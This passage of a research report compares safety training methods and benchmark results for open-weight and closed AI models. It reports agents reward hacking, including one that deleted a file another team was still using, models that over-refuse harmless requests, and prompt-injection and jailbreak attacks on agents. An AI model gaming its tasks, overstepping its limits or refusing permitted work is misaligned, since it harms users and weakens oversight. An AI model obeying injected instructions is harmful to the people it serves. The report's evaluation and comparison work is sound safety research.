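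Other developers followed quickly. In April 2024 Nvidia released Aegis, a version of Llama Guard further trained on Nvidia's own labelled examples, and published the examples. In June Ai2 released WildGuard, a classifier with a larger training set. Ai2 later reused that set as one of the three safety datasets for teaching its chat model, Tülu 3, when to refuse.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, from September 2025, adds a "controversial" label between "safe" and "unsafe" for content that some services would allow and others would not. One version checks each token of an answer as the main model writes it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released the next month, takes the customer's policy and reasons about it before classifying content, much as deliberative alignment teaches a chat model to do. In August 2026 the French company Mistral released Shieldstral, a small classifier that checks text and images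 against rules written in plain language. Mistral claims that Shieldstral matches models seven times its size, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

Classifiers are easier to adopt than the three training methods. A developer can download one and place it in front of any model without changing the model's weights, and can leave it out just as easily. Researchers have also built classifiers into their own tools. Xu and colleagues, for instance, used Llama Guard 4 to score Apertus for toxic text.

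### The lags compared

The table sets the four safety methods beside four methods that mainly make models more useful. Lags are in months.

| Method and first description | First public copy | Reproduction lag | Another developer's released model | Adoption lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI, December 2022 | Hugging Face, February 2024 | 14 | Qwen2, June 2024 (in part) | 18 |
| Character training, June 2024 | Open Character Training, November 2025 | 17 | none among the best open recipes by November 2025 | over 17 |
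| Deliberative alignment, December 2024 | STAR-1, April 2025 (in part) | 4 | unclear | unknown |
| Llama Guard, December 2023 | Aegis, April 2024 | 4 | Aegis, April 2024 | 4 |
| RLHF for general requests, March 2022 | Cui and colleagues, October 2023 | 19 | Llama 2-Chat, July 2023 | 16 |
| DPO, May 2023 | Zephyr, October 2023 | 5 | Zephyr, October 2023 | 5 |
| Reasoning training, September 2024 | TinyZero, January 2025 (one puzzle) | 4 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 |
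| Multi-teacher distillation, January 2026 | Open-MOPD, August 2026 | 7 | Nemotron 3 Ultra, June 2026 | 5 |

Reproduction lags average about ten months for the four safety methods and nine for the others. This difference does not show that safety methods are slower to copy, because small changes in the definitions can reverse the order. The safety average would fall to seven and a half months if Dromedary counted as a copy of Constitutional AI. It would rise to almost 13 months if the history of classifiers began with OpenAI's description in August 2022 and Llama Guard were the first public copy.

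How quickly a method was copied seems to depend more on its age than on its purpose. Constitutional AI and RLHF both date from 2022, when outsiders had neither DPO nor strong open chat models. Hugging Face's copy of Constitutional AI relied mainly on Mistral 7B Instruct, which had come out about four months earlier, in September 2023. STAR-1 followed R1 by less than three months. Character training is the only later method that was slow to be copied, and Anthropic had not published its procedure. Secrecy can't fully explain the delay, because OpenAI also kept its reasoning method secret and DeepSeek still had a comparable model within four months. Many companies wanted a reasoning model, but far fewer seem to have been trying to reproduce Claude's personality.

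The adoption column gives more support to the idea that safety methods spread slowly. Each of the four methods not aimed at safety has an adopter with a known date, and three were adopted within five months. Among the safety methods, only the classifier was adopted that quickly. Part of this difference may come from reporting, since companies describe their training for mathematics and programming at length and their safety training briefly.

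Eight hand-picked cases can't settle the question. They leave out methods that nobody copied and safety methods that a company uses but has never described, and both omissions make copying look faster than it is. Copies can also be much smaller and less thoroughly tested than the originals. Anthropic tested a 52-billion-parameter model with thousands of comparisons by crowdworkers, while Hugging Face tested a 7-billion-parameter model on ten requests. Nobody has run the originals and the copies through the same tests, so the table shows when outsiders had a working version, but not how good it was.

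### What the copies achieve

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tested the kinds of training that most of the copies use. They trained each of three pretrained models, with 8 or 9 billion parameters, in three ways. The first was SFT on example answers. The second was SFT on answers preceded by reasoning about whether the request was harmful, a method that resembles the open copies of deliberative alignment. The third was ORPO, a relative of DPO that also trains on better and worse answers.

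In each cell below, the first figure is the attack success rate on 2,000 elaborate jailbreaks. The second is the share of 250 harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused. Lower is better for both.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% / 6.0% | 59.1% / 0.4% | 51.2% / 17.2% |
| SFT | 47.8% / 59.6% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 35.3% / 62.4% |
| SFT with reasoning | 45.3% / 42.8% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 36.6% / 24.0% |
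| ORPO | 21.8% / 34.4% | 3.4% / 31.6% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

Plain SFT stopped some of the jailbreaks but made the models refuse between a third and two thirds of the harmless requests. Adding reasoning reduced those refusals in all three models and almost eliminated them in Gemma. It also worked well against a second set of 420 harmful requests, some direct and some in simpler disguises. On that set, attack success on Llama fell from 65.5% before training to 6.7%. But adding reasoning was hardly better than plain SFT against the elaborate jailbreaks. Gemma also did worse on a short version of MMLU, a knowledge test, scoring about 40% to 44% with reasoning and 53% to 55% after plain SFT.

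Training with ORPO gave the best resistance to attacks, but this may be partly because of the data. The 11,179 ORPO training requests apparently all came from a safety dataset, whereas four fifths of the 20,000 requests in the SFT runs were ordinary ones. Nguyen and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning on newly generated answers, the part of Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment that outsiders have copied least, so their results don't show how much those two methods gain from it.

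A cheap copy can thus make a small model much harder to misuse, but it often makes the model too cautious as well. Apertus 1.5 had the same problem on a larger scale. Between supervised fine-tuning and the end of alignment training, the 70-billion-parameter model went from refusing 2.9% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to refusing 67.6%, and the smaller model went from 3.6% to 81.5%. Most of the increase came during DPO.

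## Do open-weight models behave as safely as closed ones?

In most comparisons from 2025 and 2026, open-weight models carried out harmful requests more often than closed ones, and attacks on them succeeded more often. But the gap varies greatly between tests, and some closed models from Google and xAI did worse than every open-weight model tested alongside them. In many comparisons, the open and closed models also differed in other ways, such as their size or the filters around them, so a worse score does not by itself show that alignment techniques reached a developer late.

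### Harmful instructions

Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, had 72 models control a robot attendant in a simulated patient room. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medication. For each instruction, the model could choose an action for the robot or decline. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response broke the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics.

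The median violation rate was 23.7% for the 26 closed models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones. The averages by model family were as follows.

| Family | Access | Mean violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | closed | 13.5% |
| Gemini (Google) | closed | 28.0% |
| GPT (OpenAI) | closed | 36.9% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | open-weight | 63.4% |
| Gemma (Google) | open-weight | 64.4% |
| Llama (Meta) | open-weight | 80.7% |

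OpenAI's average includes an old version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which violated the principles 93.3% of the time. OpenAI models also wrote the instructions and judged the responses. That could have favoured the GPT family, but that family still came last among the closed families. Nakao and Takemoto read 45 of the responses themselves and broadly agreed with the model's judgements.

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what it was trained to refuse. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones, although the institute had jailbroken every model it tested.

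### Agents that read hostile text

Someone other than the user can also attack an agent that reads email or web pages. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them.

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares leading models on 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures the chance that at least one of 15 different injections succeeds. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, puts this chance at 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The closed Gemini 4 Argon scored 2.3%, with Claude models close behind. If the injections were independent, each one would succeed about 17% of the time against Nemotron, 7% against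 Kimi and 0.2% against Gemini.

Gray Swan had earlier run a public competition with AISI, CAISI and several large AI companies, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempted attacks on 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections*). An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Both are closed models. The rate for Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2 was 4.8%.

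The participants chose which models to attack, so some models faced more skilled attackers than others. To make the comparison fairer, Dziemian and colleagues reran up to 2,679 of the successful attacks on each model.

| Model | Access | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | closed | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | closed | 16% |
| Kimi K2, reasoning version | open-weight | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | 45% |
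| Amazon Nova 1 Premier | closed | 51% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | open-weight | 53% |

This comparison is still somewhat biased against the weaker models, because more of the attacks in the collection had originally succeeded against them. But Alibaba's open-weight model and Amazon's closed one were about equally easy to fool.

Open-weight models also differ greatly from one another. CAISI tried 31 published attacks on GLM-5.2, and none took control of it. When CAISI's software searched for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones.

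Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, tested complete agents, meaning a model plus the program that gives it tools. They built more than 50 simulated services, including email, payment and customer records, and 3,876 attack tasks. After each attack, a program checked the state of the service to see whether the harm had occurred. When the user was the attacker, attacks succeeded most often against OpenClaw running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 59.6%. When the attack came from a third party, Google's agent kit did worst, at 55.7%. The most robust agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, had an attack success rate of 25.2%.

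Chen and colleagues conclude that agents built on open models are easier to misuse directly, while closed models are much better at declining such requests. The program around the model also affects the results. Agents built with Google's and OpenAI's kits often carried out a harmful action before refusing, probably because the kits sent several tool calls at once. A model trained to refuse can therefore still get a bad score.

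### Cheating on the task

The ranking changes in tests for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score without properly doing the task. In one of Gray Swan's examples, someone asked an agent to free up storage space, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results for 25 scenarios, with each variant run five times.

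| Model or group | Access | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | closed | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | closed | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | closed | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | open-weight | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | closed | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | closed | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, so the table mainly separates them from everyone else. The best open-weight model, at 16.6%, did better than the weakest Gemini 4 model and was only a little behind Claude Opus 5. The estimates are rough, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

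### Answering questions and carrying out tasks

How safe OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models appear depends a lot on what a test asks them to do. *What Matters For Safety Alignment* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese company Huawei, compared 32 open-weight models with 3 to 235 billion parameters. It used about 22,000 prompts, many of them jailbreaks, from five standard collections and took each model's worst result on each collection. The smaller gpt-oss model ranked safest, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next second, and the larger gpt-oss model third.

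Li and colleagues attribute these results largely to reasoning, which gives a model a chance to notice a problem before it answers. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss with deliberative alignment, so the results are also some evidence that the method works in an open-weight model. But almost every item in these collections is a single request for text, so a high rank is poor evidence that gpt-oss would behave safely as an agent, for example by stopping before it sent a confidential file to the wrong person.

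CAISI put 30 questions to GLM-5.2 about attacking computer systems, each with a clearly malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even with the best of 30 published jailbreaks. But when CAISI then gave it ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a known software flaw, without mentioning a bad purpose, it never refused.

This also explains why SaferAI's results seem to contradict CAISI's. According to The Next Web, the non-profit found in August 2026 that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks it was set in offensive computer security and in biology with possible military uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the security benchmark with it. GLM-5.2 apparently declines when the user states a bad intention, while Claude also declines many tasks that are dangerous whatever the intention. In biology, CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive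 questions than the American models, though fewer than other Chinese models. These results may not hold for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the new model's weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with outside partners.

Li and colleagues ranked Google's Gemma 3 among the three safest model families, but in a study of models as robot controllers, Gemma models violated medical ethics in 64.4% of cases. The results differ partly because the robot study included very small models.

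The likely reason is that most publicly available safety training data consists of harmful questions and written refusals, with few examples of stopping halfway through a task that looked harmless at the start. Chen and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their agents were fairly robust when the harm lay in the text itself, as with sexual content or weapons, and much weaker when the harm depended on the situation, such as who would receive private data.

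### What further training does to caution

Li and colleagues also found that further training can make a model less safe. The Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers were consistently easier to attack than the originals. Newer models were not always safer either. ByteDance's Seed-OSS and Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air, both from the summer of 2025, did worse than Meta's small Llama 3.1 model from July 2024.

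The finding about distillation has at least two possible explanations. Training on long solutions to mathematics problems may weaken the model's existing tendency to refuse. Alternatively, the training answers may contain few refusals, so the model learns its teacher's reasoning but not its caution. The second explanation would fit the imitation models of 2023, which learned ChatGPT's refusals along with its style.

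Other kinds of further training have had mixed effects. Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 medical models with the general models they were built from. The violation rate was lower for the medical model in 7 of the pairs. On average it was 3.4 percentage points lower for the medical models, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All the UltraMedical models improved on the general models they were built from, whereas Meditron3 and OpenBioLLM got worse. The content of the training data probably matters more than further training itself.

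This complicates the spread of alignment, because a developer can start from a model with good safety training, add a new skill by distillation, and release a model less safe than the one it downloaded. Li and colleagues therefore recommend that developers treat safety as an explicit goal at every stage of post-training, since each new stage can otherwise undo part of an earlier one.

### Filters around closed models

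Safety comparisons do not always test open and closed models under the same conditions. When CAISI tested refusals, it used the American models as customers get them, including any separate classifiers that block dangerous requests. It ran the Chinese open-weight models as downloaded, without added filters. This is the right comparison for judging what a user can obtain, but it cannot show how much of the difference comes from training, because a filter may have blocked a request that the closed model would have answered.

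Ubicloud, a cloud-computing company, tried to remove this effect by excluding prompts that a provider blocked before they reached the model. The open models then matched Claude Opus 4.8 on standard safety benchmarks, and a gap appeared only in adversarial tests. However, filters tend to catch the most blatant requests, which the closed model would probably have refused as well, so excluding them gives the closed model no credit for some of its easiest cases.

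Filters cannot explain all of the gap in safety between open-weight and closed models. Nakao and Takemoto still found a large gap when they tested instructions such as ignoring an alarm, which a filter for weapons or hacking is not designed to catch.

### Size, date and needless refusals

Closed models are usually newer and probably larger than the open-weight models in these studies. In the robot study both properties went with better behaviour. Nakao and Takemoto fitted the violation rates of 45 open-weight models to a formula of this kind:

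violation rate = 69.2% − 10.5 × size − 13.0 × date

Size (on a logarithmic scale) and date are measured in standard deviations from the average open-weight model, and the coefficients are in percentage points. An open-weight model one standard deviation larger and one standard deviation newer than average would have an expected rate of about 46%, far below the open-weight median of 72.8% but almost twice the closed median.

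Once Nakao and Takemoto allowed for model size and release date, the differences between open-weight families practically vanished. Taken at face value, this would mean that Llama did badly because its models were old and often small, not because Meta's safety training was worse. Nakao and Takemoto call the result only suggestive, since the calculation covers just four families, and Llama's larger 70-billion-parameter models still had high violation rates.

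Release date does not explain the gap between open and closed models. Both groups improved at about the same pace, and the closed models were better throughout. Size could explain more of the gap, but outside researchers cannot adjust for it because companies do not publish the sizes of their closed models.

A model can also get a good safety score by refusing too much. Nakao and Takemoto checked for this by rewriting each harmful instruction as a harmless one. The 72 models refused 11.9% of the harmless versions on average, and their refusal rates for harmless and harmful instructions were not correlated. Blanket refusal alone therefore does not explain the closed models' lead. Within the Claude family, however, the safer versions did refuse more harmless instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%, a rate that would make an agent of little use to nurses in a hospital.

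### The choice of tests

Models can rank differently depending on the test. Seed-OSS gave unsafe responses to 0.6% of prompts in one of Li and colleagues' comparisons, and to 96.5% under one class of attack. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study of closed models, found that single-message attacks and attacks spread over a conversation produced different rankings. In the Gray Swan tracker, Google's newest models resisted prompt injection better than anyone else's but cheated more often than OpenAI's.

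Most of these studies also use a language model to decide what counts as unsafe. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), an assessment of open-weight models, warns in a disclaimer that such judgements can include false positives and false negatives and can vary between runs.

Closed models also differ from one another at least as much as they differ from open-weight ones. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the chance of a successful injection within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost an attacker to find a reliable jailbreak for help with chemical, biological or computer attacks. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found none below about $14,000.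 Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were weaker, and the estimates for the four closed models varied more than a hundredfold.

General capability explains little of this. Davies reported that scores on capability benchmarks accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, and credited the improvements to engineering effort. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost the same on a hard science test, yet attackers in the Gray Swan competition succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training recipe matters more than capability.

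### Open and closed models from the same developer

Comparing one developer's open and closed models removes some of these differences, because the developer has the same knowledge of alignment techniques for both. No study seems to have done this with models of equal size and age. Two sets of results come close, but they disagree.

In the robot study, Google's closed Gemini models had a mean violation rate of 28.0%, compared with 64.4% for its open-weight Gemma models. Google clearly had access to the methods behind Gemini without waiting for them to be published. The Gemma models are much smaller, though, which may explain most of the gap. Their results also varied more, with a standard deviation of 25 points compared with 8 for Gemini.

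OpenAI's models were much closer together. On Superagent's *Safety Benchmark for AI*, GPT-5 scored 83 out of 100, the larger gpt-oss model 81 and the smaller one 77. OpenAI released all three in August 2025, so age doesn't explain the differences. The larger gpt-oss model did as well as Anthropic's closed Claude Haiku 4.5. These scores are not strong evidence, because Superagent is a small vendor and a third of its score is for factual accuracy. But they suggest that a developer can publish the weights of a model that behaves nearly as well as its closed products, at least until someone modifies it.

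A poor safety score doesn't necessarily mean that alignment techniques were slow to reach the developer. Google knows the techniques it uses on its closed models, so if its open-weight models are less safe, the cause must be something else, such as a smaller model, a smaller budget or a different decision about how cautious the model should be. The low safety score of Hermes 3 must also have a cause other than ignorance, because safety training for chat models was public knowledge when Nous Research made the model.

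The evidence that open-weight and closed models really differ in how safely they behave is fairly strong. Several independent groups found a difference using different tests, and it remains when models of the same age are compared. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from training alone.

### Whether the gap can be given in months

Estimating a capability lag in months requires scores that rise fairly steadily, so that each open-weight model can be matched to an earlier closed model with a similar score. Two rough calculations show that current safety data doesn't allow this matching.

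The first estimate uses the robot study, whose models came out over 27 months. If the releases were spread evenly, one standard deviation in release date is about eight months. Open-weight models of a given size improved by 13 points over that time, or about 1.7 points a month. At that pace, they would need about 29 months to close the 49-point gap between the medians. That is longer than the period the study covers, so the estimate extends the trend beyond the data.

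The second uses Davies' report that the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, a 42-fold increase. If being 15 times easier to break means taking a fifteenth of the time, open-weight developers improving at that pace would catch up in a little over four months.

The method can give a lag of either four months or 29, so neither figure is reliable enough to be useful. The shorter estimate reflects a sudden improvement after particular companies worked on particular defences, and such improvements can happen in any month or not at all. Safety scores can also fall when a developer adds a new skill. Some open-weight models would even have a negative lag if compared with a closed model that has a reward-hacking rate of 62.8%.

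To produce a usable estimate, researchers would need to run the same attacks on a series of open and closed models with known release dates, without external filters, and report results for questions and tasks separately. The old closed models would also have to remain available, because attacks improve and a score from 2024 cannot replace a fresh test of a 2024 model.

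## Why do developers leave known safety methods unused?

Basic safety training for a small model costs little, as the STAR-1 dataset and the charter stage of Apertus 1.5 showed, and both are publicly documented. Yet much richer developers still release models that carry out most of the harmful instructions in some tests.

Some developers do more safety work than they report. DeepSeek said little about safety when it released R1 in January 2025. That September, in the peer-reviewed version of its paper in Nature, it disclosed that it had trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers it had labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek rated R1's safety as moderate, about the same as an early GPT-4o's, and much better with the filter it uses on its own service. It also warned that people could remove the protections by fine-tuning the model. Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes a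 similar effort, in which one model writes attack prompts, Kimi K2 answers them and a third model judges the answers. Nvidia, Alibaba and Ai2 have also described safety training for their models.

Training a model to refuse openly harmful requests is fairly common among the larger open-weight developers. They much less often test what a model could do once someone has modified it, or set written conditions for withholding the weights.

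### Testing before release

The broadest survey of such testing comes from the research organisation RAND. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that developers mostly use evaluations designed for closed models, which miss risks specific to open weights. They propose four criteria for "proportional evaluation" (PE1 to PE4). Of 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 through April 2026, one met all four criteria and most (at least 19) met none. Because the criteria cover only evaluation, a family that met none may still have had a good deal of refusal training.

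*Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a test designed for open-weight models. OpenAI's researchers acted as attackers and trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security. Even then, it did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk. METR (2025) reviewed the method as an outside party but did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. This kind of testing requires specialists and a lot of computing power, and a small developer may have neither.

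China has its own published framework. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that releases open-weight models, and the consultancy Concordia AI proposed "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that no model should cross. A developer would have to strengthen safeguards and control release if a model crossed a yellow line, and suspend deployment or development if it crossed a red line. The laboratory then tested recent models in areas such as hacking, biology, deception and self-replication, and placed all of them below the red lines. Other Chinese developers are not required to follow the framework.

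No common standard exists for deciding when or how to release an advanced open-weight model, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares practice in the EU, the United States, China and the United Kingdom. Each developer therefore decides for itself how much testing is enough.

### Z.ai and GLM-5.3

Z.ai made such a decision publicly on 14 August 2026, when it introduced GLM-5.3 but withheld the weights for two weeks of safety testing because the model was good at attacking software. Z.ai had trained it to find security flaws, but it had also become much better at exploiting them, which the company had not intended to the same degree. On ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks, Z.ai reported a score of 54.4%, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5%. All of the improvement came from further training of GLM-5.2, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points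 out, so post-training had created the danger Z.ai wanted to contain.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* describes a tiered programme that gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. The company was already selling access to the model through subscriptions and its API, so it delayed only the release of the weights. The delay still mattered because Z.ai can watch for misuse on its own service and cut off a customer. It acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used the published weights.

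The weights of GLM-5.3 appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) describes the model card as unusually frank. Z.ai wrote in the card that the model's attack skills had grown faster than expected, especially in the later steps of an exploit. The licence was also stricter than the MIT licence of GLM-5.2. According to ilsoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*, companies that sell access to the model and earn more than a set amount must pass a security review by Z.ai. This gives Z.ai some influence over large hosts, but not over criminals who run the model privately.

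OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had responded on 17 August by warning that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI and Anthropic permanently restrict their most capable hacking models to registered organisations, whereas Z.ai's restrictions ended after two weeks. Two months later Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, so any hardening Z.ai did in August had not prevented this. The delay was probably more useful to defenders, who had two weeks to use the model to find flaws before everyone could download it.

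The delay also did Z.ai very little harm. GLM-5.3 still tied with Kimi K3, the leading open-weight model, on Artificial Analysis' general index. Other developers could accept a delay of this length too, even if they could not afford OpenAI's tests.

### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine developers on a much wider range of practices. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, used public documents and a questionnaire to gather evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall results and those for three of the areas.

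| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba are only one step below OpenAI and Google on current harms, a category that includes several benchmarks of how safely models behave. But both fail on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and outside review. The biggest shortfall is again in testing, which fits RAND's finding. The experts noted that Alibaba did better than expected on the benchmarks, and they thought the two companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than their own safety leadership.

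Open weights alone do not explain a bad grade. On the index's scale, where an A is 4.0, the open-weight developers Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral average 0.64, and xAI, whose leading models are closed, scored 0.65.

Mistral told AFP that the framework did not suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. This objection is fair for some indicators. One covers the protection of safeguards against fine-tuning, which is far easier for a company that keeps its weights private. On others, companies get credit for answering the institute's own questionnaire and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI did not answer the questionnaire, so the experts had less evidence about them. But Mistral also did badly on the safety benchmarks, which its openness does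 not explain. The index leaves out Moonshot, Nvidia and Ai2.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is a stricter assessment that covers only safety frameworks. It grades the twelve companies that had published one on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. According to the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral have not yet published a full framework.

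### Cost and lost capability

Cost is a weak explanation for why large developers skip safety training, since Ai2 did this training for Tülu 3 with a small fraction of DeepSeek's money. Developers have more reason to worry that the training will reduce capability. A developer facing a release date may drop a stage that seems to lower other scores, as the Apertus team did with the charter stage of its larger model.

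Cost does not fully explain why developers leave known safety methods unused. The security company F5 (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, and the version with 4 billion parameters scored 80 on its security index. The version with 2 billion scored under 2 and refused almost nothing. Alibaba plainly had the method and the data, and training the smaller model would have cost less. A very small model may be worse at recognising harm, but STAR-1's training improved models with 1.5 billion parameters, so safety training can still help at that size. More likely, Alibaba considered safety less important in a model that people run on phones or use for simple tasks. F5 disagrees that safety matters less in such models, partly because companies use them to sort requests before passing them to larger ones. F5 also sells security products, so it has an interest in the result.

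Staff time is probably scarcer than computing power. Public safety data rarely covers harm that emerges during an agent's task, so staff have to build and check such scenarios themselves. They may also have to repeat the safety training after each later training stage.

### Refusals that drive users away

Hugging Face encountered needless refusals in July 2026 while investigating the attack on its systems by OpenAI's agents. Closed American models declined to help because of their safeguards, so its staff used GLM-5.2 instead, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. An attacker and a victim may ask a model almost the same question about malicious code, and a developer whose model refuses to answer loses the victim as a customer.

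Poor safety training makes models refuse harmless requests, as it did with Apertus 1.5. Alibaba's researchers ran into the same problem when they used Qwen3Guard as a reward model. Rewarding safety alone encouraged the model they were training to refuse or answer vaguely, so they added a penalty for unjustified refusals. Developers without time for such corrections have some reason to err on the side of too little caution.

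This explains why developers are reluctant to train models to refuse security research requests, where honest users have much to lose from refusals. It explains much less of the models' weakness against prompt injection, because no customer wants an agent to obey instructions that a stranger has hidden in an email.

### Leaving safeguards to the customer

Mistral released its first chat model in 2023 without any moderation and said it looked forward to working with the community on guardrails. A reasonable argument for such a choice is that a hospital, a games company and a security team need different rules, and each can put a classifier such as Llama Guard in front of the model. DeepSeek's own results for R1 also suggest that filters help a lot.

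Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, says that people who run models themselves want alignment built in by default (cited in Whitehead, 2026, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*). A small company may have downloaded a model because it had no team to train one. DeepSeek's filter runs on DeepSeek's service, so anyone who downloads R1 gets only the moderately safe model unless they build their own filter, which someone who wants to misuse the model won't do.

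### Competition on price and scores

Open-weight developers find it especially hard to earn money from safety. Any company with servers can offer a published model to customers, and competition between hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing, as the Manhattan Institute observes. The developer pays for the safety work, and hosts benefit from it for free unless the licence requires payment. The Stanford institute HAI considers the long-term business prospects of Chinese open-weight developers uncertain. Companies in that position have reason to spend on whatever brings in users quickly.

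Developers do not seem to lose customers over weak safety. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese models' share of business use rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026, according to a report that RedMonk cites. The share grew even though several Chinese models were doing badly in published safety tests. However, OpenRouter's customers are only part of the market, and price probably attracted many of them to Chinese models.

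Developers respond to safety scores when a well-known test exists. Ubicloud found that three of four models, including the open-weight Kimi and Nemotron, refused 96% to 99% of the requests in HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The exception was DeepSeek V4 Pro, which averaged 78.9 over five safety benchmarks, compared with 93.6 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The same models did worse in adversarial tests, which suggests that developers train for the tests that buyers look up. If so, harder public tests could change what developers do. Gray Swan has been making some with Nvidia.

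Competition also affects closed developers. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold, and some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

### The belief that safeguards are pointless

Anyone with the weights can fine-tune a model until it stops refusing, and the developer cannot recall copies. Some people conclude that safety training in an open-weight model is wasted effort, an argument that MacCarthy (2026) describes and disputes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*.

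The argument is strongest for a determined attacker with some technical skill. It does not apply to the many users who run a model without modifying it, including people who would ask for something dangerous on impulse but would not train a model to get it. It also does not apply to prompt injection, where the safeguard protects the person who controls the weights, so that person has no reason to remove it.

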